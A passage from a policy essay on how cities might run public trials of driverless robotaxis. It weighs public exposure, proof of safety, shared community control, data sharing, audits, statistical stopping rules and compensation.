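| Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Doubtful: the trial offered residents no rides |
| Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Partly met: insurance can pay for an injury but can't undo it |

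The New York trial does well on safety but poorly on choice. Van de Poel offers the four conditions on autonomy as a substitute for individual consent, because getting everyone's consent is rarely practical when a technology affects a whole community. The trial properly meets only one of them. Uber's tests in Tempe would do much worse overall, because the company supervised its operators badly and the state did little to check.

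The conditions also conflict. A monitor in every car limits the risk but makes it harder to gather evidence that would justify the next stage.

### Exposure, proof or shared control

Some people think exposure to self-driving cars should come first. Waymo has published safety figures covering hundreds of millions of miles, but these haven't made Americans in general more comfortable with the cars, while San Franciscans, who see them every day, have become more comfortable. If most people will never read a crash statistic, watching a car wait for a wheelchair user may be the only evidence that reaches them. Only a large fleet can supply proof about deaths, so that proof can't come before deployment. Participants in the British workshops recognized that they would demand much more evidence before deployment than after it. And if the cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests, more people will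 die if deployment waits for public opinion.

Others want proof of safety before the public is exposed to self-driving vehicles. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, argued for this in JURIST's *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*. They wrote in September 2023, after one robotaxi had got stuck in wet cement and another had collided with a fire truck, and a month before Cruise's worst crash. They argued that companies earn trust through their conduct, and compared the industry with American railroads, which lost public goodwill by resisting air brakes and safer couplers and later faced heavy regulation.

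The best argument on this side is that riders can't judge safety from the back seat. Passengers notice jerky braking, but almost none of them will encounter a fault that appears once in a million miles. Exposure could therefore make people comfortable with a dangerous car. Uber's operator in Tempe had plenty of experience with the car, yet she was looking at her phone in the moments before it struck and killed a pedestrian.

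A third view is that the people affected should share control of the trial. Evidence can establish how many injuries to expect, but not how many are acceptable or whose streets should be used for the trial. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation. They also found that riding in a driverless car made people more trusting, but that riders wanted communities to have a say just as much as non-riders did. Goedicke and colleagues' argument about consent also supports shared control, as does the popularity of the citizens' board among Slovic's students.

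Several of these disagreements are factual. The case for exposure depends on people who would never volunteer for a ride also coming to trust the cars, and continuing to trust them. The evidence from San Francisco supports this, but the Dunedin study doesn't. The case for proof depends on tests, audits and simulations catching most of the dangerous faults before the public encounters the cars, which is plausible for faults that someone has thought to look for. Shared control will produce evidence only if residents are willing to let a trial continue when it goes well. Minneapolis gives some reason to doubt that they will, since much of the opposition there was about drivers' jobs.

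Someone could accept these facts and still disagree, on the grounds that pedestrians are entitled to a say because they carry the risk, whether or not giving them one raises anybody's trust.

### Public data and independent analysis

Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share detailed data from their test vehicles, especially about crashes, near-crashes and moments when the automation disengaged. They see this as a kind of compensation, because the public takes the risk now and will get most of the benefits later. Sharing data could also prevent some injuries directly, since a junction that causes errors in one company's cars may well cause them in another's.

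There are good reasons to make trial data public, but little evidence that doing so increases trust. Participants in the British workshops said that having the data available would reassure them, even if they might never look at it. Sharing it need not delay a trial much. The larger risks are to privacy and possibly to the reliability of the data. If reporters count every time a monitor takes over, a company has a reason to discourage monitors from taking over, which would improve the reported figures while making the streets more dangerous. Regulators could avoid this by publishing full details of crashes but only combined figures for near-misses across several companies.

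People say they most want independent analysis. After the workshops, the Department for Transport's researchers asked participants which kind of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle was safe. Of the 84, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and only 6 chose experience from trials. Participants openly distrusted information from manufacturers. These answers cast doubt on the expectation that rides will persuade people, though the group wasn't a representative sample, and people may not know what would change their minds.

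Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transportation agency, has long questioned reports by Waymo and its competitors that their fleets make streets safer, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. An auditor could answer some of these doubts, though the audit would delay a trial's expansion by a few months. But an auditor who sees only what the company hands over could be misled, as California's officials were when Cruise's staff didn't tell them that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

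### Stopping rules

If the company and officials agree beforehand on what will halt a trial, the company can't explain away a bad result, and officials can't shut down a good trial because of one negative headline. However, it is difficult to choose the number that should trigger a halt.

The pilot's 50 driverless cars cover 2 million miles in a year. Human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes over that distance. The table gives the chance that each rule would pause the trial during the year.

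| True injury-crash rate | Pause at the first injury crash | Pause at the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| As low as Waymo's | 74% | 1% |
| Half the human rate | 98% | 33% |
| Same as human drivers | Over 99% | 87% |
| Twice the human rate | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Pausing at the first injury crash would interrupt almost every trial, good or bad, so a pause would not show whether the cars were dangerous. Waiting for the fifth separates safe cars from dangerous ones much better, but the city would be accepting four injury crashes before any automatic pause, and would have to say so publicly. A sensible rule would also pause the trial immediately after a death or when someone conceals evidence, whatever the count.

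Nobody seems to have measured whether stopping rules make people trust a trial more. The closest evidence comes from interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), in which passengers expressed more trust in robotaxis that had been tested in stages, starting in limited areas with safety operators. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how a trial expands rather than how it stops, and it comes from people who already use the service.

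### Compensation and a local power to halt

The rationale for compensation is that people hurt in someone else's experiment shouldn't have to pay for their injuries. A 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car first and recover the money from the manufacturer later, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. Widen and Koopman want American law to recognize that an automated vehicle owes other road users a duty of care, and to hold the manufacturer responsible. Neither change would delay a trial for long or reduce the data it collects, although insurance could be expensive for a small company. There is no good evidence that compensation increases trust, and if a city advertised it too eagerly, residents might conclude that the city expected injuries.

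A local power to halt trials is the most contentious term because it can prevent the most evidence from being collected. Widen and Koopman support a limited version, in which local governments could respond to local conditions. Community oversight is popular in surveys, which suggests that people would welcome this power, but a city where trust rose after residents gained it would be stronger evidence. San Francisco is a partial counterexample to the idea that trust requires local control, since support grew there even though the state had overruled the city's objections.

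How much driving a trial would lose depends on how the city's power to stop it works. A 30-day pause would lose the 50-car trial about 8% of its year's driving, while a permanent halt after the first month would lose it more than 90%. A city could be allowed to order a short pause on its own when a listed safety event occurs, such as a car blocking a fire engine, but be required to give its reasons in writing. It would need the state regulator's agreement to end the trial permanently. The city could then act immediately to protect residents, while a council that mainly wanted to protect drivers' jobs would have to argue for that openly, in a separate law.
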